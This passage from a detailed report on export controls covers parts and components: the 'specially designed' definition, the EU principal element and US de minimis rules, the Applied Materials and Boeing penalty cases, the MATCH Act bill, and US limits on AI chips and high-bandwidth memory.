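The differences between the two versions matter because an exporter has to check the Munitions List first. Suppose a part for a weapon on that list is identical to one in a military truck on the Commerce list. If the truck is in production and not named on the Munitions List, the State Department's version releases the part. But the Commerce Department's version may catch it, because the truck is a controlled product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) says this happens in many cases. An exporter may have to apply the phrase three times, once for the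 Munitions List, once for the Commerce list's military entries and once for the rest of that list.

### Missile parts under the new definition

The Commerce Department no longer has a separate definition of "specially designed" for missile goods. Its current regulations still label some terms as applying only in the missile regime's context, but this term has one definition for the whole Commerce list. In 2012 the department said it believed its draft definition was consistent with the missile regime's, but it also asked the public whether the draft would bring any goods under missile controls or release any from them.

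The two definitions can classify the same part differently. A missile pump that also suits a chemical plant is not specially designed under the annex. The American definition covers it as a part for a missile unless an exception applies, for instance because the exporter can prove that the developer had both uses in mind. A bolt with a shape that only one missile can use is specially designed under the annex, but the American definition exempts it as common hardware.

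### One fuel pump, released and caught

The Bureau of Industry and Security explains part of the test with the example of an aircraft fuel pump. In its example, the pump is already used in a civil aircraft that is in production and faces only anti-terrorism controls, and the manufacturer adapts it for a military aircraft. The military aircraft is on the Commerce list, the Munitions List does not cover the pump, and officials have never ruled on the pump.

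In the Bureau's first example, the manufacturer changes the civil pump only enough to fit the space available in the military aircraft. The definition catches the new pump because it is a part for a controlled aircraft and is not common hardware. But the definition then releases it as equivalent to a part already in use, because it has the same function and performance as the civil pump and its form changed only to make it fit. The manufacturer doesn't need records of why the original pump was designed.

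In the other example, the manufacturer also uses stronger materials so the pump can work at a higher pressure. That changes its performance, so it no longer counts as equivalent to the civil pump. Whether it needs a licence now depends on what the manufacturer can prove about its development.

If the files contain only a contract with the maker of the military aircraft, the pump remains caught as specially designed. If design papers and marketing plans from the time show that the manufacturer also meant it for a new civil aircraft, it was developed for both and is released. Patent applications and contracts can also serve as evidence. Together, the documents must establish what the developer knew. They must also date from the pump's development, so a statement written years later, when a civil customer appears, is not enough.

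A manufacturer without such records may still avoid the "specially designed" label if a civil aircraft fitted with the stronger pump goes into production. The pump would then match a part in use in a lightly controlled product, and its military origin would no longer matter. In 2012 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a radiator designed in the 1980s for large military vehicles. It became cheaper, and a manufacturer put it in a fire truck that entered production in 2010. The fire truck was not on the control list, so the radiator was no longer specially designed. To keep controlling such a radiator, the government would have to name it on a list.

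### Criticism of the new test

Some commenters on the reform complained that the new military entries did not make the Commerce list more "positive", meaning that the entries still did not name the parts they controlled. They also feared that the entries would cover dual-use goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the aim of naming parts but did not want to accidentally remove controls on any while moving them between lists. It did not expect the new entries to cover goods that had previously been purely civil or dual-use.

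The definition only partly met the aim of keeping designers' intentions out of the test. The exceptions for common hardware and equivalent parts depend on facts that an exporter can check today. But three of the Commerce Department's exceptions depend on what the developer knew, perhaps decades ago. These three favour large firms with good records over dealers who buy old stock. Two identical parts can be treated differently because only one manufacturer kept its files, at least until an uncontrolled product containing the part reaches production.

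The exception for parts developed for both uses may also reopen the gap that the appeals court closed in 2004. The current definition, applied to the 1988 entry for presses, would catch the Indian panel as a part for a large press. But Fiber Materials supplied the panel to run an uncontrolled press as well, and Subilia's letter, written before the shipment, recorded the plan to use it with a larger one. Those facts helped convict the defendants, but on a literal reading of the exception they could now help release the panel from control. This would be so even if the panel were sold mainly for large presses, because the Bureau of Industry and Security says that a part's first use and main market are irrelevant to this exception.

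Prosecutors could reply that the small press was only a cover and that the company had developed the panel for the large one. The later order for a separate two-zone panel would support that argument. A catch-all control could also require a licence if the exporter knew that the equipment was for missiles. But both arguments depend on proving what the company knew or intended, which the reform was meant to make unnecessary.

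## Boeing's gyro chip and Applied Materials' machines: controlled parts in larger products

The Indian press case was about whether a part's control status depends on the machine it is made for. Governments also have to decide whether a product needs a licence because it contains a controlled part. European and Australian officials ask how important the part is to the product. For foreign-made goods containing American parts, the US Commerce Department asks what share of the goods' value those parts represent. The State Department continues to control a military part whatever product it is built into.

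A company can also try to avoid needing an export licence by moving assembly abroad. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, began building machines in Massachusetts, finished them in South Korea and sold them to a restricted Chinese customer. In February 2026 it agreed to pay $252 million for doing so without licences.

### The principal element rule

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) sets out the EU's rule in a general note at the front of the control list. An uncontrolled product needs a licence if a controlled component is its principal element and could feasibly be removed or used for another purpose. To decide whether a component is the principal element, officials weigh the quantity and value of the controlled components, the know-how in them, and any "other special circumstances". The rule covers whole industrial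 plants as well as single machines.

Suppose a surveying instrument sells for €50,000 and contains a controlled gyroscope worth €35,000. The instrument almost certainly needs a licence, because the gyroscope accounts for 70% of the price and a technician could unscrew it in minutes. The same gyroscope does not make an airliner need a licence, because it is a tiny part of what the buyer is paying for.

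An instrument is harder to classify when the gyroscope makes up 30% of the price but is by far the most difficult part to make. The note sets no percentage, so two officials could reasonably disagree. The note is still more lenient than the missile regime's rule for Category I items, which applies however small a share of the product the item represents.

The Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) has the same rule under the heading "Incorporated goods". Britain inherited the rule from the EU. The UK Government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) takes its dual-use entries from a retained EU regulation, and that rule appears in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2199* (2019), which updated the EU list while Britain was still a member.

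The rule also applies to nuclear-related goods. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) reproduces the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, which contains the rule in almost identical words. The list's next note covers component parts in general, on which the members could agree only on an aim. Each government will do what it can to stop exports of parts from defeating the controls, and "will continue to seek a workable definition for component parts".

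The EU applies the principal element rule to its whole list, including the entries that come from the Wassenaar Arrangement. Wassenaar's own *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) has no equivalent among its general notes or closing statements, so another member could adopt the same entries without the rule.

Wassenaar has narrower rules for particular goods. Exporters may not pass off crude metal as a finished product to avoid a control on the metal. Equipment specially designed for medical use is exempt even if it contains a listed item, regardless of the item's value or how easily it can be removed. By contrast, exporters must check encryption functions against the list even when they are only one component or function of a larger product.

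### The US de minimis rule

When a foreign factory builds American parts into its own product, US export law may still apply to the finished product. The de minimis rule exempts products with only a little controlled American content. The exporter works out the share by value:

*share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished product*

For most destinations, US controls apply to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. For a few countries under the strictest US restrictions, including Iran, Cuba and North Korea, the limit is 10%. An American part counts as controlled only if it would need a licence to go to the same country on its own.

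Suppose a German firm puts a controlled American gyroscope worth $6,000 into a navigation instrument that sells for $30,000. The gyroscope makes up 20% of the price, so the firm can sell the instrument to India without American permission, but not to Iran. If the firm cut the price to $20,000, the share would rise to 30% and US controls would also apply to the sale to India, even though the gyroscope would be no more useful in a missile.

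The rule is easier to apply than the EU's because an exporter can calculate the controlled part's share of the product's value without asking an official. But that share does not reflect how easily a buyer could remove the part, and a manufacturer can lower it by adding expensive, unrelated features.

The Commerce Department sets no minimum for some goods it considers too sensitive. American military and satellite parts count at any value if the product containing them is going to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Since 2023, certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, have also had no minimum if they are for making advanced chips and the country they come from does not control them itself. The separate foreign direct product rule can extend US controls to a foreign product with no American parts if its maker used certain American technology or equipment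 to produce it.

Before calculating the American parts' share of a foreign product's value, an exporter must show that the parts are "incorporated" in the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) sets three conditions. The foreign equipment must need the part to work, its maker must customarily include the part in sales, and the two must travel together when the equipment leaves the foreign country. A maker could not put a controlled American computer in the same crate as an unrelated machine and calculate the share from their combined value.

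### A missile chip in Boeing's airliners

American arms rules have no general exemption of this kind. An item on the State Department's Munitions List stays under those rules after someone builds it into a product that is not on the list, unless the rules make a specific exception. Exporters call this the "see-through" rule, because officials look through the product to the part inside.

Boeing had difficulty with the QRS-11, a small quartz sensor chip that cost less than $2,000 and measured how fast an object was turning. American forces used it to guide the Maverick missile, and it was on the Munitions List. Boeing's airliners carried it in a standby instrument that shows pilots whether the aircraft is level if the main displays fail.

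Between 2000 and 2003 Boeing exported more than 90 airliners containing the chip without the required State Department licences. Some went to China. American law has barred exports of Munitions List items to China since the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, unless the president grants a waiver. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million to settle the State Department's charges.

A $2,000 chip makes up 0.004% of the value of a $50 million airliner. Nobody would call it the principal element, and it would make no sense to buy an airliner to get one. A missile maker would do better to get the chip by ordering spare standby instruments, which cost far less and look normal among an airline's purchases. The State Department's rule treats aircraft and spare instruments the same way, so it stops missile makers from using the spares but also requires licenses for a great many harmless aircraft.

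After these exports, the US government moved the chip to the Commerce Department's control when it is part of a civil aircraft's standby instruments. That solved Boeing's problem but left the rule for other military parts unchanged, so foreign manufacturers still had a reason to avoid American military parts, which was one of the complaints behind the 2013 reform.

### When a machine's licence covers its parts

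Section 770.2 of the Commerce Department's export regulations gives a more lenient interpretation for complete machines that leave the United States. If a machine is ready for export as a unit, whatever permission covers the machine also covers its normal components, so they do not need separate licences. The interpretation does not apply if someone builds a part into a machine to evade a licence requirement.

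Parts shipped separately, whether as spares, as replacements or for resale, lose this protection. Each one needs a licence if its own list entry requires one for that destination. A pump that needs no licence inside a machine can therefore need one when shipped on its own.

The table compares the rules for a controlled $2,000 chip in an airliner and in a spare instrument with an illustrative price of $6,000. It omits the special exceptions.

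| Rule | Chip in a $50 million airliner | Chip in a $6,000 spare instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Principal element rule | The airliner needs no licence because of the chip | The instrument may need one, depending on the know-how in the chip and how easily it comes out |
| US de minimis rule, if the product is foreign-made | The share is 0.004%, so US controls do not apply | The share is 33%, so they do |
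| Commerce Department interpretation, if the product is American-made | The airliner's own list entry decides | The instrument's own list entry decides |
| US arms rules, if the chip is on the Munitions List | The chip remains controlled | The chip remains controlled |

Two of these rules depend on where the product comes from. To use the de minimis rule, a company must first show that its product is foreign-made, and this was the weak point in Applied Materials' case.

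### Ion implanters built in two countries

An ion implanter fires charged atoms into silicon wafers to change how the silicon conducts electricity. Applied Materials builds its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, as sets of three or four large modules. It used to ship the modules straight to customers' factories. A protective enclosure and an automation unit came from Asia by way of Singapore, and the company installed them with the modules on site.

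One of the biggest customers was SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's leading contract chipmaker, which is partly state-owned. From 2016 to 2020 SMIC bought 180 chipmaking tools from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion. Most of those tools needed no licence, because their entries on the control list were among the least restrictive.

On 25 September 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security told Applied Materials by letter that implanters and certain other goods needed a licence to be shipped to SMIC, because of the risk of military use. On 18 December it put SMIC on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that face extra export restrictions. From then on, any item subject to US export rules needed a licence if the buyer was SMIC, whatever the item could do.

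Applied Materials had been preparing for this since the spring of 2020, when its trade compliance staff started discussing a "dual-build" process that would move some of the work to South Korea. Four days before the Bureau's letter, the company made its last unlicensed shipment from Gloucester directly to SMIC. The day after the letter, a managing director told employees they needed to go into "hyper drive" on Korea.

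The dual-build process began with an order from SMIC. Workers in Gloucester partly built the modules and shipped them to a subsidiary in South Korea, along with the power supplies, controllers, software and other parts needed to finish them. All of these parts, including the foreign-made ones, came from Applied Materials' stock in Gloucester. Workers in Korea completed and tested most of the modules and sent them on to SMIC, where Applied Materials added the enclosure and automation unit as before. One type, the "facilities" module of the high-current machines, was only stored in Korea before being sent on.

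The company used this process only for SMIC. It went on shipping implanters to its other customers from Gloucester, and even expanded production there.

Applied Materials had strong commercial reasons to hurry. It had applied for licences to ship directly from Gloucester, but was still waiting in January 2021, when a manager warned that competitors were telling SMIC they could "deliver now". The company expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year if SMIC bought implanters elsewhere, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC stopped buying from it altogether.

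The first dual-build shipment left in March 2021. The Bureau counted 54 unlicensed shipments up to June 2022, worth $118,450,150, and two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each:

*118,450,150 + (2 × 3,900,000) = $126,250,150*

The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed a penalty of $252,500,300, twice the value of the transactions and the most the law allows. The Bureau's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) describes this as the second-highest penalty it has ever imposed.

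### The company's argument

Applied Materials believed that the work in Korea turned the implanters into foreign goods. It borrowed the "substantial transformation" test from customs law, where officials use it to decide which country a product comes from. *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs’ Substantial Transformation Test*, an analysis by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that a product passes if it emerges from manufacturing with a new name, character or use. Officials may consider how complex the work was and how many hours it took.

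The company's trade compliance staff drew up a checklist based on this test, giving heavy weight to labour hours. The company's computer system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block for each order that met the checklist. The staff accepted that American parts needing a licence under the new restrictions could not be shipped to SMIC on their own from any country, but they thought the same did not apply to a finished Korean machine containing such parts.

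If the implanters were Korean, the company could apply the de minimis rule. A machine that was mostly American by value could still pass the rule's 25% limit, probably because the calculation counts only parts that need a licence for the destination country, and many parts of these machines probably needed none for China in general. SMIC's place on the Entity List would not have changed which parts counted.

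### The Bureau's answer

The Bureau replied that substantial transformation is a customs concept that does not appear in the export regulations. American goods remain under those regulations wherever they are. The implanters were American because the company had begun building them in the United States for a particular customer, then sent virtually everything needed to finish them from Gloucester solely for that purpose. Further assembly and testing abroad did not change their origin.

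The de minimis rule therefore did not apply, since it covers only foreign-made products. The Bureau found that workers in Korea had put American parts into half-built machines from America, so there was no Korean machine for the parts to be incorporated into. According to the company's lawyers, a high-voltage power supply, a cable and perhaps some minor parts had reached Korea by other routes, but the Bureau did not think this "little or no" foreign supply mattered. It also rejected the emphasis on labour, because a product's origin and its controlled content do not depend on the hours spent working on it.

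The Bureau's answer makes sense, because the company's argument would have let an American manufacturer send any lightly controlled machine to an Entity List customer by finishing it in another country. The listing would then have had little effect beyond creating jobs in that country. It is also hard to argue that the facilities modules were transformed in Korea, since nobody there did anything to them. And the company knew that the same implanters needed a licence if shipped directly from Gloucester, because it was applying for one.

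Lawyers disagree about whether the Bureau accused the company of trying to evade the controls. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) reports that the Bureau cited evidence of "active evasion", while ArentFox Schiff says the Bureau made no such accusation. The order supports ArentFox Schiff because it repeatedly attributes the violations to a misunderstanding of the rules, although it also describes in detail the company's wish to keep selling to SMIC.

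Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to two audits of its exports to China. The Bureau also imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it, and will cancel it if the company pays and completes the audits on time. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at the company. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without taking action.

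### How foreign a machine has to be

ArentFox Schiff mainly objects that the Bureau rejected one test of origin without supplying another. The order implies that a foreign-made product needs a certain amount of foreign content that did not pass through the United States, but gives no figure. The firm asks whether the result would have changed if the foreign parts had gone straight to Korea, and whether it matters which parts are foreign. It also asks about parts that a company ships from the United States for general stock rather than to fill a particular order.

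Suppose a Korean factory buys American modules for stock, adds a Korean frame, power supply and control system worth 40% of the machine, and then looks for a buyer. That machine is probably foreign-made, because production did not begin in the United States and much of the content was never there. If the Korean parts were worth only 10%, the manufacturer would have little guidance, because the Bureau relied on several facts about Applied Materials together and did not explain which were essential.

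Customs officers might regard an implanter finished in Korea as Korean, even though the Bureau regards it as American. ArentFox Schiff thinks confusion is likely, but that the practical effects may be limited because the two decisions serve different purposes.

No court ruled on the Bureau's reading of "foreign-made", because Applied Materials settled. The company would have had a weak case on these facts. No request for the Bureau's opinion on the Korean plan appears in the order, although the company was asking the Bureau for licences at the time and had a great deal of money at stake. A firm with a real factory abroad and a more even mix of parts would have better grounds to complain that nobody had told it what counted as "foreign-made".

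### Parts for China's toolmakers

A Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy American machines may buy Chinese ones, and the makers of those machines need pumps, valves, lenses and control systems. If they can import these parts, they can build some of the machines their customers are not allowed to import. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences for many items that an exporter knows are for making chipmaking equipment in China. In December 2024 it also added a number of Chinese equipment makers to the Entity List. But suppliers in other countries follow only their own governments' rules unless US controls also cover their products.

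A bill before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would close much of this gap. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026) announced the bill on 2 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), and the Senate has a companion bill.

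The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) treats components in two ways. The first concerns exports to anywhere in China or the other countries of concern, which include Russia and Iran. Officials would have to list chipmaking equipment, "or a component therefor", that none of these countries makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Exporters would then need a licence, which officials would normally refuse. Existing factories owned by foreign companies could keep buying.

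Under this test, a part's importance depends on whether China can replace it. The list would include a special lens that only one German firm can make, but not a pump that Chinese firms already make well, unless the bill covers the pump automatically. Officials would have to judge China's abilities as of the day the bill became law. The bill has no clear way to take the lens off the list if a Chinese firm learns to make an equivalent two years later.

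The bill is much stricter about parts sold to the toolmakers themselves. It would restrict any facility of a chipmaking-equipment company headquartered in a country of concern, along with the company's subsidiaries and research partners. The restriction would cover every item that is, or could be, subject to US export rules, even a valve that China also makes. The bill's opening findings name Naura, AMEC and several other Chinese toolmakers, and state that such companies should not benefit from American or allied components.

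Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, which the US administration could extend once by up to 90 days. After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls, with a de minimis limit of zero, to exports from any allied country that had not done so. A foreign product could also fall under US control because it contains a foreign chip presumably designed or made with American technology. A Japanese vacuum pump with an ordinary control chip could then need American permission to go to a Chinese toolmaker. This resembles the State Department's rule for the gyro chip in Boeing's airliners, except that the part need not have any military use.

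The bill also suggests using parts to control complete machines. American officials could restrict what foreign manufacturers do with "essential components" already under US jurisdiction. A Dutch company that needed an American component for its lithography machines would then have to promise not to sell those machines to certain Chinese customers.

### The dispute over the MATCH Act

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that current rules let foreign firms take business that American firms have to refuse. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says that allied companies can sell and service tools in China that their American competitors cannot, and that Chinese buyers use front companies and subsidiaries to get around restrictions. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers the bill necessary to keep the American lead in AI computing power.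 The Applied Materials case gives some support to the complaint about competitors, because the company's managers believed foreign rivals could quickly supply most of what it was selling to SMIC.

The bill's main targets are ASML of the Netherlands and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The Dutch government objects to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may export. *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in late November that his country would not have its policies "dictated to it". He was trying to keep the bill out of the annual US defence bill because he thought inclusion would make it much more likely to pass.

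At a meeting on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). That does not fully answer the American complaint, which is largely about sales that European law permits. His other point, that allies should agree on controls rather than impose them on one another, is stronger. The United States needs allied officials to inspect shipments and investigate companies in their own countries, and those officials may be less willing to enforce rules that their governments opposed.

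Another objection is that Congress would make the controls too rigid. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that writing them into a statute would make them almost impossible to change, whereas an administration can now revise them as it likes. The original text would limit this rigidity by expiring after five years, but that is a long time in chipmaking. Lawmakers have already amended the bill at least once, removing a blanket ban on tools that etch patterns into very cold wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

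The component rules would also affect companies that do not make complete machines. ASML depends on two German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf. Zeiss has warned that the bill would place a disproportionate burden on European firms and could disrupt supply chains. In early December 2026 the bill had not become law, and the Dutch government was still trying to have it removed from the defence bill.

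## AI chips below the limit: adding up the power of many small parts

The missile regime measures rocket motors one at a time, so two motors that each fall just below its limit stay in the lower tier even if the buyer straps them together. This approach works badly for computers, because engineers normally build powerful computers by joining many processors. AI developers train their largest models on thousands of chips. Some export rules therefore add up the performance of parts, and others try to identify small parts that would be powerful in combination.

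### Boards that combine into a controlled computer

Entry 4.A.3 of the Wassenaar list, which appears in the EU list as 4A003, sets a performance limit for computers. In the European Commission's 2025 list, the limit is 70 weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion calculations a second, and the weighting counts some types of processor less than others. The measure includes only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, the precise arithmetic that scientific simulations need. The limit rises as ordinary computers improve, and the American version was 29 a few years ago.

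The entry also covers electronic assemblies, such as processor boards, that a manufacturer has specially designed or modified to exceed the limit when combined. Suppose a firm sells boards rated at 20 weighted teraflops each, and customers can link up to four. Four boards reach 80, so the firm needs a licence to ship even one board separately. If the design allowed only three, the total would be 60 and the boards would be exempt.

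Whether the entry applies depends on the largest combination of boards the design allows, so the firm cannot avoid the control by shipping them one at a time. The missile regime has no such rule for rocket parts that arrive in separate shipments.

External links specially designed to combine the performance of several computers also need a licence if each link carries more than 2 gigabytes a second in one direction. Passive cables, connections inside a computer and ordinary network controllers are exempt.

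Elsewhere in the EU list, whether parts count together depends on whether they work together. One entry covers boards that turn electrical signals into digital data through several channels. Officials add up the channels' sampling rates if the channels take turns sampling, but count only the fastest channel if each works independently.

Entry 4A003 misses much of the hardware used for AI. Its rule on combinations applies only to specially designed or modified assemblies, so a customer can link ordinary servers over a standard network without triggering it. AI training also relies heavily on calculations with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which the 64-bit measure doesn't count.

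### The 2022 limits and Nvidia's slower links

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a separate export-control entry for AI chips, 3A090. A chip needed a licence for China if it reached both of two limits. One was a processing score of 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The other was a data rate of 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results, so slow links leave their processors idle.

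Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by slowing the links between chips without changing the processors. Its A800, made for the Chinese market, was an A100 with the data rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. Buyers could partly make up for the slower links by using more chips or by arranging the work so that the chips communicated less. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reports that some chips not covered by the 2022 entry could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

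### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the data rate, which was the limit Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. It also rewrote the processing score, because companies had complained that nobody had defined an "operation". The new score is called total processing performance, or TPP:

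*TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length*

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. An exporter can therefore usually find the TPP by multiplying the speed on the chip's data sheet by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

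BIS also added a measure of how much performance a chip gets from its silicon:

*performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres*

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. Only processor dies made with advanced types of transistor count towards the area.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
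| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Under the 2023 rule, exports of upper-tier data-centre chips to China faced a presumption of denial. Exporters could send lower-tier chips there without a licence if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming and other consumer chips, were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800.

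### What happens when a designer divides a chip

Consider a data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,700 and a die of 280 square millimetres:

*1,700 ÷ 280 ≈ 6.1*

Its density exceeds 5.92, so the chip is in the upper tier, although its TPP is only about a third of 4,800.

Three of these chips have a combined TPP of 5,100 on 840 square millimetres of silicon. A single die with the same total would exceed 4,800 TPP and fall in the upper tier. Splitting the design into three chips brings each one well below 4,800 but leaves the density at 6.1, which makes density a useful measure against splitting. BIS said it wanted to stop buyers from getting around the rule with a larger number of smaller chips that would be "equally powerful" in combination.

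A designer can still lower the density by spreading the same performance over more silicon. The 1,700-point chip would have a density of 4.25 on a die of 400 square millimetres, which falls into the lower tier, and 2.8 on a die of 600 square millimetres, where neither tier would apply. But three of the 600-square-millimetre chips would need 1,800 square millimetres of silicon instead of 840, which makes them more expensive to produce.

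Nvidia did something similar with the H20, its next chip for China. Its TPP was 2,368, just under the 2,400 line, and its large die brought its density down to about 2.9. It also had fast memory and fast links, which the 2023 limits did not measure. In April 2025 the US government nevertheless told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

The other way to avoid the controls is to make the chip very small. A chip with a TPP of 1,500 falls in neither tier, whatever its density, but four of them have a combined TPP of 6,000. The buyer would need more boards, cables and power, and would lose some performance to communication between the chips. BIS made combining small chips more expensive but not impossible. It confirmed in a reply to one company that the limits in 3A090 apply to the performance of a single chip, whereas the older computer entry counts the combined performance of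 several.

The EU's list has no density test. Its 2025 entry for AI chips applies at a TPP of 6,000, so it would not cover the 1,700-point chip. In the list's example, 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits reaches 6,000, but 300 × 16 is only 4,800. The correct figure is 375 trillion. The error may come from the American rule, where the limit is 4,800.

### Computers that contain one controlled chip

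A separate US entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain a 3A090 chip. One company objected that a single chip could bring a whole civilian product under control, much like the State Department's rule for the gyro chip in Boeing's airliners. The company asked BIS to apply the interpretation under which a machine's licence covers its normal parts, unless someone built a part in to evade the rules.

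BIS refused, because buyers could otherwise get controlled chips by ordering them inside computers. It denied that this was a "see-through" rule, arguing that the chip changes the computer's technical characteristics and so puts the computer in a different entry. This distinction matters little to an exporter, who needs a licence because of one chip either way.

However, 4A090 is narrower than the company feared because it applies only to general-purpose computers. BIS said it would not put a DNA sequencing machine or a network router in that category, even if it contained a powerful chip. A buyer could in theory strip chips out of DNA sequencers, but this would be an expensive way to get them.

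Some companies also objected that the 2022 rule would help Chinese suppliers. BIS accepted that this might happen, but said it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that Chinese organisations needed and China did not make. Another commenter argued that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips. BIS replied that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons need advanced ones.

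One commenter wanted more time before such rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers. Huawei's later purchases suggest this concern was realistic.

### TSMC-made dies in Huawei's processors

Many companies design chips but pay a foundry to manufacture them. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Since 2020, American rules have barred it from supplying the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. In October 2024, news outlets reported that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, had found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor.

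Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* suggested two possible innocent explanations: Huawei might have been using stock from before the restrictions, or TSMC might have had a licence. But it said old stock was unlikely to account for sales of more than half a million processors in a year.

Evidence soon suggested that Huawei had obtained the chips through front companies. TSMC stopped supplying those customers and began an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The article cites a CSIS report, which found that TSMC had made large quantities of the chips for Huawei's shell companies and shipped them to China in violation of US export controls.

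Unnamed government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated Huawei's stockpile at more than 2.9 million, according to The Decoder. The public evidence doesn't support a much more precise figure than 2 to 3 million.

Huawei's more powerful processor, the Ascend 910C, joins two 910B dies, so two million dies would make at most a million 910Cs. According to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, CSIS estimated about 750,000, which implies that about a quarter would be lost in assembly. The SemiAnalysis figure would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs before any losses.

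Chip designers also have good engineering reasons for joining dies. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so two small ones can be cheaper to make than one big one. Each die in the 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, an AI research organisation. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably switched to smaller dies because it now depends much more on the Chinese foundry SMIC, which has more trouble making large dies without defects.

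### Fast memory as a needed component

A processor die also needs a supply of data. AI chips get it from high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) brought this memory under control as a component in its own right, in entry 3A090.c. The limit is again a density:

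*memory bandwidth density = gigabytes a second ÷ area in square millimetres*

The entry covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A 100-square-millimetre stack that delivers 400 gigabytes a second reaches 4, so exporting it to China requires a licence whatever the buyer plans to do with it. BIS did not have to decide whether the memory was specially designed for AI.

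The entry does not cover memory already packaged with a processor if processing is the package's main function. Officials assess such a package by the processor's own scores. This avoids controlling the same product twice, but a seller might get around the control by attaching fast memory to a weak, uncontrolled processor and letting the buyer remove the memory. The EU's principal element rule is meant for cases like this.

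Memory seems to have been a good component to control. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 AI processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, and argued that the shortage of memory would limit Huawei more than the supply of dies would. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them.

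The advantage may not last. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950 uses Huawei's own custom memory, with 128 gigabytes in one version and 144 in the other. If Huawei can make enough of that memory, the American control will matter less, as the ban on Russian rocket know-how did once India had a working engine.

### A presumption for foundries

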